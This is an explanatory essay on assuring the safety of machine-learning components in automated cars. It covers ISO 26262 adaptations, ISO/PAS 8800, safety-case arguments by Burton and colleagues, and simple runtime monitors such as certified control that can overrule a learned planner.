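Without a specification, developers lose about half of both the verification and the testing methods. Without interpretability, they lose three quarters of the verification methods but keep nearly all the tests, which need only inputs and outputs. The calculation doesn't cover components that lack both, such as a pedestrian detector based on a neural network. Only methods that need neither can be used on such a component, so its scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

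Salay and Czarnecki's first change requires developers to justify the use of learning. If a programmed component would be acceptable, they must program it. Their example is a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres, which nobody can specify completely. A requirement to detect all obstacles within 10 metres is stricter, because it includes pedestrians, but they considered it precise enough to program with radar or laser sensors. However, "obstacle" may also be hard to specify, since in an example by Spanfelner and colleagues, a drinks can made a radar-controlled brake engage.

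In the original standard, requirement 6.4.1 says that developers must write safety requirements for each software function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. The adapted version keeps this sentence and adds that the requirements must consist of the strongest partial specification that the developers can define and a specification of the data for training, validation and testing. The data should cover the range of inputs, with more examples where an error would be riskier.

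A partial specification is a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, although it does not fix every output. One example is that anything the detector calls a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. Another is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output alone. Let F be the detector, I an image and g a function that shifts the contents of an image one pixel to the right. The invariant is then

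F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

A rule like this covers an unlimited number of cases, while a test image checks only one. Developers can use it to generate training images, build it into the loss function, check the trained model against it, and use it to catch wrong outputs while the car is driving. Such rules need care, since a few people have been taller than 8 feet, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that this one holds with high likelihood.

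Under the original requirement 6.4.8, developers must verify that the safety requirements agree with the technical safety requirements, the system design and the hardware-software interface. In the new version, they must also verify that the safety requirements adequately cover the input domain. For the detector, a reviewer would have to check whether the partial specification and the data requirements together cover darkness, rain and people in wheelchairs. Ordinary code would not need this check, because a complete specification would already cover the input domain.

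Requirement 9.4.5 checks the completeness of the tests by having developers measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If the coverage is insufficient, they must add tests or give a rationale. Salay and Czarnecki suggest substitutes for neural networks, such as neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's units the tests activate. They also reword the requirement so that any added tests must comply with the data requirements. Otherwise, a developer could raise the coverage with images that a car would never encounter.

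Some of the original requirements are demanding even without changes. Under requirement 9.4.3, developers must show that a unit achieves its specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki infer that developers must carefully assess every failure on the test set, at every ASIL. For a detector with a 1% error rate on 10,000 test images, that would mean assessing 100 failures. Under a further new requirement, developers must find out why each test passed or failed, since a detector that recognises pedestrians by the pavement under their feet could pass for the wrong reason.

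That requirement depends on interpretability, which was already one of the obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that many of their requirements are still research topics and that the field has yet to agree on most of its best practices. This is a serious problem for a process standard, because engineers trust the methods in Part 6 from long experience of what they prevent, and nobody had comparable experience with neuron coverage. A company could have followed the rewritten Part 6 in full without knowing how much safer its detector had become.

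### What ISO adopted

The second edition of ISO 26262 came out in December 2018, four months after Salay and Czarnecki's report. ISO reviewed the software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), in 2024 and confirmed it as current. The new edition extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles but did little for learned components. It still deals with hazards from malfunctions, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

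ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO first published it in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a form it uses for guidance needed before a full standard is ready. That version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse that could lead directly to hazardous behaviour. The full standard, published under the same title in June 2022 and now under review, covers insufficiencies in the specification as well as in performance.

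ISO published separate guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need ISO/PAS 8800. The estimator doesn't need ISO 21448 because it uses no complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector would need all three standards.

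The recommendations of 2017 have fared as follows:

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Count harm without a malfunction as a hazard | Partly adopted, in ISO 21448 instead of ISO 26262 |
| Look for faults peculiar to learning | Adopted in ISO/PAS 8800, which classifies the root causes of AI errors and has a clause on safety analysis |
| Specify the training set | Adopted in ISO/PAS 8800, which describes a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis to maintenance |
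| Allow learning only in individual components | Not adopted |
| State techniques by their intent | ISO/PAS 8800 relies on principles and an assurance argument for each project |

Despite the match, ISO's committee may not have drawn on the 2017 paper, since other engineers were making similar suggestions. Salay and Czarnecki had drafted numbered obligations for every project, but ISO decided that applications of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore helps developers construct a safety argument for their own system, which is closer to the safety case that Burton and colleagues proposed. This avoids turning open research problems into obligations, but assessors may find it harder to agree on whether a company has done enough.

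*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 on different grounds, for assuming that someone has already divided the car's total acceptable risk into targets for each AI component. To set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector, engineers would need to know how often pedestrians step into the road, how many consecutive images the detector can miss before the car brakes too late, and what the other sensors would catch. According to the framework, such targets do not exist for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions but may ask a person to take over.

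The guidance is still changing. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision since 10 February 2026, and shows two proposed successors as abandoned. A revision of Part 6 of ISO 26262 began on 21 October 2024, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards body. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a company blog post, predicts that the third edition will tailor Part 6 to machine learning and will not appear before 2027. The amendments would then be in Part 6, where Salay and colleagues first wanted them, about ten years after they proposed them.

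### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end systems, such as the neural network that Bojarski and colleagues trained in 2016 to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. ISO 26262 calls for a hierarchy of components so that an assessor can examine each one and then how they interact, but an end-to-end system has only one component.

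An analyst might still find a part of the trained network that behaves like a lane detector. Salay and colleagues considered this an inadequate substitute, because retraining is unstable and could arbitrarily rearrange such parts. They also cited Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theoretical finding that end-to-end training can need exponentially more data than a programmed architecture. Salay and Czarnecki excluded end-to-end systems from their rewrite of Part 6.

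The main argument shows that end-to-end driving does not suit the standard, not that it causes more accidents. End-to-end and modular systems also differ partly in degree. Salay and colleagues acknowledged that a single learned component can become too complex in the same way, and the inner workings of a pedestrian detector are already opaque. But a modular car produces a list of detected objects, which a tester can compare with what was on the road. In an end-to-end car, a missed pedestrian may show up only as a wrong steering or braking command, and the tester has to work out why.

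Developers now deploy end-to-end driving models despite this advice, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not rule them out. It is "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions", and one of its annexes covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. If developers could identify these units reliably, an assessor would again have parts to examine. Developers would still have to repeat the work after retraining because of the instability that worried Salay and colleagues, and ISO/PAS 8800 provides for validating and approving a retrained model again.

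Developers can also assess an end-to-end system statistically, since measuring how often a whole car fails does not require knowledge of its parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that its statistical methods largely apply whatever the underlying technology, although machine learning needs extra care over problems such as overfitting. With an end-to-end model, developers would not have to divide the car's acceptable risk among separate perception and planning components. But the single model would have to meet the target for the whole car, and developers would have to demonstrate a very low failure rate without being able to combine evidence about separate parts.

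## Arguing safety from first principles with a safety case

A company that cannot cite an accepted list of methods can still try to persuade an assessor directly by stating what it claims about a learned component, working out what could make the claim false, and producing evidence on each point. Burton and colleagues proposed this in 2017 for highly automated driving and called it arguing from "first principles". They kept ISO 26262 for hardware faults and coding errors, so compliance with the standard becomes one part of a larger argument, and the rest concerns functional insufficiencies.

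The difficulty of the argument depends on choices developers make before training. An end-to-end system has requirements as general as avoiding collisions, which are hard to turn into measurable criteria. A network that keeps learning while the car drives is harder to validate than one that stops learning before release, and the hardest case is a fleet in which each car learns separately. Burton and colleagues took an easier case, the kind they expected car makers to start with. A convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, learns before release to detect objects in camera pictures. A collision-avoidance system then checks its output against other sensors.

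### The claim and what it assumes

The top goal of their diagram, G1, claims that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. Judging this claim requires knowing how well the detector has to perform, so context element C1 refers to its functional and performance requirements. These requirements come from a separate safety case for the whole car, which Burton and colleagues left out of scope, noting that it has its own unsolved problems.

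A typical requirement has four unspecified values. The detector must locate every person from a distance of X1, with a sideways accuracy of X2, a false negative rate of X3 (people it misses) and a false positive rate of X4 (detections of people who are not there). All four may vary with the car's speed or the time left before a collision.

The argument also rests on three assumptions:

- A1 concerns the surroundings, such as which objects the car will meet and how often. A developer might assume that few people walk in the carriageway, which would be wrong during a street festival.
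- A2 concerns the detector's inputs. One example in the paper is that the camera has enough resolution to show a person 100 metres away. A dirty lens could make this false.
- A3 concerns the potential of the method. It holds that the chosen network could meet the requirements, given suitable settings and data. A network small enough for a cheap onboard computer might never tell a distant child from a bollard, however many images the developer collects.

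Burton and colleagues recommended design by contract, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers designing the car's braking can then rely on the detector's guarantee without studying its weights. But a false assumption can undermine G1 even if all the evidence about the network is sound.

### From a stopping distance to a miss rate

A car's stopping distance limits how long its detector has to find a pedestrian. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 40 metres, the car has 17 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which to detect the person. At 10 frames a second, that gives the detector about 12 frames.

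The number of frames falls quickly as speed rises:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Frames available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 36 |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 12 |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 5 |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 0 |

At 70 km/h even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision, so the car would have to drive more slowly or see further. The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car at 50 km/h needs 31 metres to stop and has only 6 frames for detection.

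Now suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the same person in all 12 frames is

0.1¹² = 10⁻¹², or one in a million million.

The detector may be less safe than that suggests, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light, and whatever causes a miss in one frame may cause a miss in all of them. In the worst case, the detector sees nine people in ten in every frame and never sees the tenth. Its miss rate per frame is still 10%, but the probability of missing a person in every frame is also 10%.

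Even a much weaker common cause invalidates the calculation. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in every frame, and misses each of the others in about 9.1% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The average miss rate is still 10% per frame, but the probability of missing a pedestrian in every frame is now about 1%, ten billion times the figure for independent frames.

A safety requirement should therefore limit how often the detector misses a person throughout an approach, and testers should measure misses per person as well as per frame. They should also account for how many detections the rest of the car needs. If the braking system waits for three detections to avoid braking for false ones, the car fails whenever the detector finds the person in two frames or fewer. If misses are independent, this raises the probability of failure from 10⁻¹² to about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

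Burton's University of York blog post, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), described how a network might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person. A plausibility check can catch this error, because a pedestrian in the middle of the picture should not vanish within milliseconds. The check does not help if the network never detected the pedestrian.

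### Five causes of failure

To support G1, Burton and colleagues used a strategy, S1, that divides the argument by the causes of functional insufficiencies in machine learning. They took these causes from earlier work, including that of Amodei and colleagues and of Varshney, and turned each into a sub-goal.

**G2: the developers have defined the environment well, and the training data reflect it.** Since the data serve as the specification, gaps in them matter most for dangerous situations, which are rare and hard to record. For example, any detector must handle a child running out from between parked cars, but nobody can safely stage that with real children.

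**G3: the function is robust against distributional shift.** Burton and colleagues considered this shift inevitable on open roads. Vehicles and clothing change over the years, and people change their behaviour in response to the cars. For example, pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them in ways not found in any earlier recording.

**G4: the function behaves uniformly over critical classes of situations.** A detector that finds a cyclist in one picture should also find the cyclist in a picture that differs by a little sensor noise. Researchers can construct adversarial examples, which look almost the same as ordinary inputs but make a network give a completely different answer with high confidence. It was unclear how often these would arise naturally on the road. Burton and colleagues were interested in them mainly as a sign that a network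 has given weight to the wrong features.

**G5: the function is robust against differences between the training platform and the car.** In the car, an image may pass through filters and buffers before it reaches the network. If these differ from the ones used in training, the network may depend on image features that are no longer present. For example, it might have learned to detect people by the sharp outlines that one image filter produces, and then miss them when the car's filter produces softer outlines. This goal also covers faults in the training software.

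**G6: the function is robust against changes in the car around it.** A manufacturer may fit the same detector to a saloon and a van. The van's camera sits higher, so it records people from a different angle. Burton and colleagues also required each new version of the detector to handle every situation that the old one handled safely, even if it performs better overall. An update that halved total errors but made the detector start missing people with umbrellas would not meet this requirement.

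S1 is the weak step. Even if the developer establishes all five sub-goals, G1 follows only if there is no important sixth cause, and the 2017 argument does not rule one out. Varshney's list of possible worlds had a similar gap. Still, an explicit list lets a critic name a missing cause and ask where it belongs.

### Which evidence could support which goal

Burton and colleagues discussed five kinds of evidence and expected every sub-goal to need more than one. For training data, they considered its volume, its coverage of known critical scenarios such as night driving, and systematic ways to reduce the number of unforeseen critical scenarios. Explanations of the learned function include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Uncertainty estimates are meant to isolate the model's epistemic uncertainty, which may indicate gaps in the data.

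Black-box tests examine only inputs and outputs. Testers can use real, altered or computer-generated images, but if they use synthetic images, the safety case must also assume that the results carry over to the road. While the car is driving, run-time measures compare the detector's output with earlier frames or with radar, or check whether the car is encountering the mix of objects that its developers assumed.

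The discussion ties some of this evidence to particular causes but does not allocate it systematically. In the table below, the second column follows links that Burton and colleagues made or clearly implied, and the third is an interpretation:

| Evidence | Link in the 2017 proposal | Other goals it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Training data coverage | G2: the data include known critical scenarios | G4: every critical class has enough examples |
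| Explanation of the learned function | G5: a saliency map may reveal reliance on an accidental feature of the training images | G4: the detector responds to the person and not to the pavement |
| Uncertainty estimates | G2: high uncertainty about one class may reveal a gap in the data | G3: rising uncertainty may be an early sign of shift |
| Black-box tests | G2: tests on the road check whether engineers understood the critical scenarios | G4, G5 and G6: testers repeat the same cases with added noise, on the car's computer and with a new camera position |
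| Run-time measures | G3: a monitor notices that the mix of objects has changed | G4: tracking bridges a gap of one or two frames |

G6 has the least support because only repeated testing provides direct evidence for it. A manufacturer with 20 combinations of camera and body shape would have to repeat many of the tests for each, or argue that some combinations are alike.

Burton and colleagues wrote that the field still had to develop entirely new verification techniques and show that they work. A separate dispute concerns how much evidence from data, the trained model and experience on the road can each prove.

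### Three gaps and an argument that continues after release

A year later, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, reorganised the argument around pedestrian detection. They considered driving a set distance insufficient, because a safe journey may not include all the relevant conditions. Their top goal is that the function does what its designers intend, and three sub-goals address the points where the result can differ from that intention.

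Underspecification occurs when the intended function is more varied than the written specification. If the specification omits firefighters, the data may contain none, and the detector may not recognise one in full gear. The semantic gap is the difference between what people implicitly understand by safety and what the description conveys. Engineers may all know what a pedestrian is but not tell the people labelling images whether to mark someone on a kick scooter as a pedestrian. The deductive gap arises when developers carry invalid assumptions from one level of the design to the next, so that the network learns the wrong features even though the description was right.

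These sub-goals have 15 smaller targets and 34 numbered items of evidence beneath them, from accident databases to checks after a change of hardware. The earlier causes reappear, mostly under the deductive gap, but the new structure adds two steps before training where an error could enter. This helps in the firefighter example because more testing would not reveal the problem if the test set came from the same incomplete specification.

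Gauerhof, Munk and Burton also described how the car could compensate for a known weakness in the detector. It could suspend classification when the image has too little contrast, or lower the reported confidence at speeds that blur the image. It could also drive more cautiously while the detector's confidence is low, for example by keeping a greater distance.

The arguments described so far are completed before release, but Burton wrote in his University of York post that a perfect argument will never be possible at that stage. He wanted developers to monitor cars in use to find weaknesses in the network and check their assumptions about the environment. In *Continuous Argument Engineering*, Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018) made revising the argument their central theme and presented it as a way to tackle uncertainty in systems based on machine learning. Matsuno, Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2019)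 extended the work to tests in *Tackling Uncertainty in Safety Assurance for Machine Learning*.

Keeping a large safety case up to date by hand would be slow. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes attaching tags to the parts of the argument and expressing each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. After a change, software can search the argument and highlight the evidence that no longer holds. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency brake. If its maker moved the camera, a search could find every test result that depends on the old position.

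Gauerhof's doctoral thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), proposes explicit links between requirements, data, trained models and test results. These links could restore some of the traceability that engineers have with ordinary code. An assessor could at least follow a requirement about partly hidden pedestrians to the images that test it.

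### When a tidy diagram hides weak evidence

A safety case can look complete when it is not. Every goal in the diagram may have evidence beneath it, but the diagram shows a proof and a guess in the same way. The layout shows that someone has thought about each point, and readers can easily take this to mean that the point is settled. A company also has an interest in the conclusion, and whoever draws the diagram usually knows which conclusion it has to support.

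The 2018 diagram illustrates the danger, although Gauerhof, Munk and Burton were open about what it lacked. They stated that they had not justified the claim that closing the three gaps is sufficient, and they did not evaluate their validation targets. They supported their choice of a convolutional network by noting that such networks win image-classification contests and assuming that this success carries over. That may be a fair reason to choose a type of network, but it is weak evidence of safety. Gauerhof argues in her thesis that the best method in a comparison might still not be good enough, while one with a lower average score might be safe.

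Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, responded by asking for a second layer of argument. The first layer argues that the detector is safe, and a confidence argument explains why anyone should trust a particular step in the first. They marked six such steps on a general diagram for trained models. The doubts in the last column apply those steps to the stopping-distance example:

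| Step | What the company has to justify | A possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its assumptions about the driving environment and the rest of the car | Can the car brake at 6 m/s² in the rain? |
| 2 | That the model's performance requirements are strict enough for the whole car | Does a 10% miss rate presume independent frames? |
| 3 | The training process and the choice of model | Is the network too small to recognise people at 40 metres? |
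| 4 | The training data | Do they include people half hidden by prams? |
| 5 | The test data | Do they have the same gaps as the training data? |
| 6 | The step from test results to the performance claim | Does the score count frames or people? |

Burton and colleagues also wrote down what a performance claim means. Let i be an input and M the trained model. A(i) is true when the input satisfies the assumptions, and G(i, M(i)) is true when the model's output satisfies the safety guarantee. The company claims that

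P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > required performance

In words, the detector meets its guarantee often enough whenever the assumptions hold. Nobody can test every possible input, so the company measures something on a sample S. Writing E(S) for the result, such as the share of tests passed, the safety case relies on this inference:

if E(S) > target, then P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > required performance

The diagram shows the whole inference as one line between a box of evidence and a goal. Burton and colleagues replaced that line with four claims that the company must defend: the sample can reveal the faults that matter, it represents the inputs the car will meet, the measured quantity correlates with safe performance, and the result extends to all inputs, including those where the model fails for reasons nobody has identified.

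Burton and colleagues tried this on a requirement that the detector find partly hidden pedestrians. The obvious evidence is a good score on a test set that includes such people. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and searched it for channels that respond to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. Ten channels were active for 80% to 85% of the uncovered figures but for only 5% to 25% of the covered ones.

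The paper interprets this as a sign that the network might depend too much on legs, which a test score alone would not reveal. The evidence for this dependence is limited. The researchers chose these channels because they respond to the lower body, so a fall in activity was to be expected. The paper does not report how many people the detector missed once their legs were hidden, and in the printed example the detector still found the woman. The experiment does show how inspecting the network can suggest a test, in this case one with many more people standing behind cars and prams.

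Ordinary test sets did poorly against the four claims. They may not expose a systematic weakness, they tend to share the biases of the training data, and even a representative set can lack rare critical cases. By contrast, a method by Huang and colleagues searches exhaustively for harmful small changes to an image. Its result is sound for the region it searches, but that region covers only the surroundings of chosen starting images, and the result's relation to performance on the road is unclear.

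Burton and colleagues accepted much of the objection, concluding that existing methods provide evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case. In a confidence argument, the company must explain why its test set should convince anyone, and an assessor can use that explanation to decide what to ask. The confidence argument does not improve the test set, and it can be as weak as the argument it is meant to support, since the same company writes both. The 2018 paper had already noted that the industry had no agreement on how much evidence is enough, or on when a company may stop testing. More recently, Burton and Herd, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, have traced the uncertainty in such arguments to the complexity of both the models and their tasks. If they are right, better diagrams can remove only part of that uncertainty.

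### AMLAS, UL 4600 and the law

The Bosch engineers later worked with safety researchers at the University of York. In a joint paper from 2020, reprinted in Gauerhof's thesis, they began with a requirement for the whole car, that it stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is on it. They used this to derive requirements for the detector, and then for the detector's data and training. The process had five stages: eliciting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The developers were to produce evidence for the safety case at each stage instead of assembling it at the end.

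York's guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021), adds a scoping stage before these five and provides a template in Goal Structuring Notation for each part of the argument. It is organized by stage of development, whereas the 2017 proposal was organized by cause of failure. This helps engineers see what to produce next, but a cause such as distributional shift now spans several stages, and someone has to check that it isn't missed. Following AMLAS is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

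UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers the entire vehicle and makes the safety case its central document. It lists the topics the case must address but sets no pass mark for the vehicle's performance. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. When Gauerhof submitted her thesis in 2022, she described the standard as not yet established and still under revision. ISO/PAS 8800 now takes a similar approach for AI components.

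Regulators have also proposed using safety cases. In January 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case. United Nations negotiators spent 2025 drafting an international regulation on automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, with adoption due in June 2026. These proposals concern the safety case for the whole vehicle, which Burton and colleagues left outside their scope. An argument like theirs would form one part of that case, and the regulator's assessors would still have to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough.

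Developers of general-purpose AI now discuss safety cases too, as in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The top claim is harder to write for a general-purpose model, because the model has no single task and so no stopping distance from which to derive an acceptable error rate.

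## Surrounding the learned component with a simpler monitor

A safety case for a learned detector has to show that the detector performs well enough, and Burton and colleagues concluded that existing methods gave only limited evidence for such a claim. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) suggested that a car maker let the learned component drive, but certify simpler software that can overrule it instead. Since people write that simpler software line by line, the methods of ISO 26262 still apply to it. Koopman and Wagner thought this approach "within reach", although certifying the algorithms that do the driving remained a significant challenge.

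### Five obstacles to testing an autonomous car

Koopman and Wagner looked for the places where an autonomous car does not fit the V model, and identified five:

- Driver out of the loop: nobody in the car can correct its mistakes, which raises the ASIL of many hazards.
- Complex requirements: the car has to cope with bad weather, roadworks, animals and local driving habits, and testers cannot check a requirement that nobody wrote down.
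- Non-deterministic algorithms: a planner that tries out random paths may brake in one run of a test and swerve in the next, so a single pass proves little.
- Inductive learning: a model generalises from examples, which leaves testers without a design to compare it with.
- Fail-operational systems: after a fault, the car has to keep working at least until it has stopped somewhere safe.

A monitor helps with complex requirements, randomness and learning, because a check on the output does not depend on how the software produced it. It does not make up for the lack of a driver, and on its own it makes the last obstacle worse, since switching off the driving software leaves a moving car with nothing in control. The proposal therefore needs a third part, a controller that can bring the car to a stop.

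### From a rejected plan to a safe stop

Engineers first separate safety requirements from functional ones. The functional requirements cover what makes a good journey, such as smooth braking and a sensible choice of lane. The safety requirements are invariants, conditions that must hold at all times, such as keeping enough distance from the car ahead. A short list of invariants can rule out much of the dangerous driving even if nobody can specify good driving completely. Together, the invariants define a safety envelope, and any behavior by the learned component is allowed within it.

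Koopman and Wagner divide the work between two modules, an actuator and a monitor. The actuator, which here means software and not a motor, generates the driving commands. It contains the learned or otherwise complex algorithms, and its developers can build it to a low ASIL. The monitor checks the actuator's output against the invariants and has to meet a high ASIL. This division works only if the monitor catches every dangerous output and is tested regularly, because its own failure could otherwise go unnoticed.

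If the actuator violates an invariant, the monitor shuts it down and a failover controller takes over for a short "failover mission", which ends when the car has stopped safely. The monitor has to act while the failover controller can still succeed. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certified Control* how Simplex, an older architecture for two controllers, makes this condition precise. Designers define a safe region and, within it, a smaller recovery region from which the simpler controller can always keep the system safe. The simpler controller takes over at the edge of the recovery region, before the system reaches the edge of the safe region. The Boeing 777 similarly has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Railways and nuclear power plants also use safety monitors, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps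 in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, 45 metres behind another car. Its planner has learned from recordings of human drivers, who often follow too closely, and it proposes closing the gap to 15 metres. The monitor has a minimum gap for each combination of speeds, which a formal rule can supply, and here it is 40 metres. The monitor calculates that the plan would break this limit, so it rejects the plan and disconnects the planner. The failover controller keeps the car in its lane and brakes at 3 m/s², or harder if the car ahead slows down. At 3 m/s², the car stops after about 8 seconds and 104 metres.

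The failover controller is practical because it only has to work for this short time. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours of use, and it was working at the start, the chance that it fails during an 8-second stop is about one in 4.3 million. A controller that had to finish an hour's journey would be about 430 times as likely to fail and might need a backup of its own. But a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be safer for everyone behind, but it takes longer and the controller has to know whether the hard shoulder is free.

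### What the car maker still has to prove

With a monitor, the developers have to show that it catches dangerous gaps the planner proposes and that the failover controller then stops the car. They no longer have to show that the planner almost never proposes such a gap. A mistake in what the planner has learned then reduces the car's availability and strands the passengers, but doesn't hurt anyone.

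The gain can be large. If the planner proposes a dangerous gap once every 100 hours and the monitor misses one such proposal in 10,000, a dangerous gap gets through about once in a million hours. The planner's developers would have struggled to reach that rate through better training alone. However, the calculation holds only if the monitor's misses are independent of the planner's mistakes.

The monitor must also accept good plans. If it checks the plan ten times a second and wrongly rejects one plan in a million, the car makes a needless stop about every 28 hours. A company could reduce these stops by loosening the limits, but the monitor would then miss more dangers, so the architecture does not fully separate availability from safety.

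Koopman and Wagner combined the monitor with phased deployment. A company would start in a narrow set of conditions and relax them step by step, for example from dry motorways in daylight to rain, then darkness, then city streets. The requirements for the first phase need not cover cyclists at junctions, and engineers can learn from each phase before they write the requirements for the next. Because fog may form mid-journey, the monitor also has to check that the car is still within the permitted conditions, and leaving them has to trigger a failover mission too.

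They also recommended fault injection, in which testers cause faults on purpose, to test rare cases more efficiently. A tester could freeze the camera image, shift the radar's distance readings, or replace the planner with a program that keeps proposing dangerous gaps. If the real planner proposes one every 100 hours, 10,000 injected proposals test the monitor as many times as a million hours of driving would. Developers would still learn less from the injected proposals than from the driving, because testers inject only the faults they think of.

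### The monitor also has to see the road

To reject the 15-metre gap, the monitor needed the other car's position. If it gets that from the same learned detector as the planner, and the detector misses the car, both modules will treat the road as empty. If such shared misses cause just 1% of the planner's dangerous proposals, the monitor will let through at least one dangerous gap every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the rate calculated earlier. Improving the monitor's code cannot prevent these failures. Simplex has the same weakness because it duplicates the controller but not the interpretation of sensor data.

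Jackson and colleagues were at first attracted to the idea of giving the monitor its own perception, but they rejected it. They argued that a conventional monitor cannot be verifiable (simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions) all at once. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, uses radar to detect that a car in front is dangerously close, but it is not sensitive because it may brake too late to avoid the collision. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but nobody can verify it.

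Snow shows how the conflict arises. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that counts every close reflection as an obstacle will stop the car in a snow shower, but one that ignores anything blocking less than 10% of the pulses may miss a motorcycle. An algorithm that tells snowflakes from motorcycles could solve the problem, but it would add complexity to a monitor that was supposed to be simple.

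Jackson and colleagues support this with examples, not a proof, and they accept that a monitor lacking one of the three properties may still be useful. A monitor that catches most of the planner's errors is enough for a car maker that only wants fewer collisions. The objection is more serious if the safety argument depends on the monitor, because the certified part then contains an unverified part.

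### Which replies have evidence behind them

One reply is to give the monitor different sensors, such as radar when the main detector uses a camera. This removes some shared causes of failure, though the two sensors may still fail together. Using different sensors also doesn't simplify the software that interprets the readings.

A more promising approach is to give the monitor a simpler task. The planner may need objects classified as cyclists or pedestrians to predict their movements, but a monitor can do much of its job by checking only whether the space ahead is occupied. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes an earlier monitor of this kind, which used lidar to build an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground are free. It detected objects that the main perception system had missed and corrected the errors, but needed a lot of computing power. Keeping false alarms rare while still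 catching every missed object remained difficult. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) also aimed for verifiable collision avoidance when obstacle detection fails.

Jackson and colleagues simplified the monitor's task further. In their design, called certified control, the main controller must supply evidence that its plan is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. This helps because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a selection of lidar points. A pulse that returns from 60 metres away shows that nothing blocked its path up to that distance. If such points cover the whole cross-section of the lane, no obstacle both wider and taller than the spacing between them can lie between the car and the points.

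The controller removes the points that it takes for snowflakes and sends the rest to the monitor. The monitor checks that every remaining point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and deletes its points, this leaves a hole, the check fails, and the monitor blocks the plan. The controller cannot fill the hole with invented points because the design requires the sensor to sign its data.

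They tested this on a one-tenth scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when there was enough room ahead despite the confetti. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected the controller's plan. They proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The controller had 2,162 lines, but 2,064 of those were in general-purpose libraries, so comparing the totals somewhat overstates the design's benefit. Still, not having to verify those libraries is a real advantage.

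The guarantee is narrow. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and a paper bag blocks them just as a rock does. The points also do not show whether a car is about to pull out of a side road. The controller must also supply evidence of this sort for its plan, which an end-to-end network does not ordinarily do.

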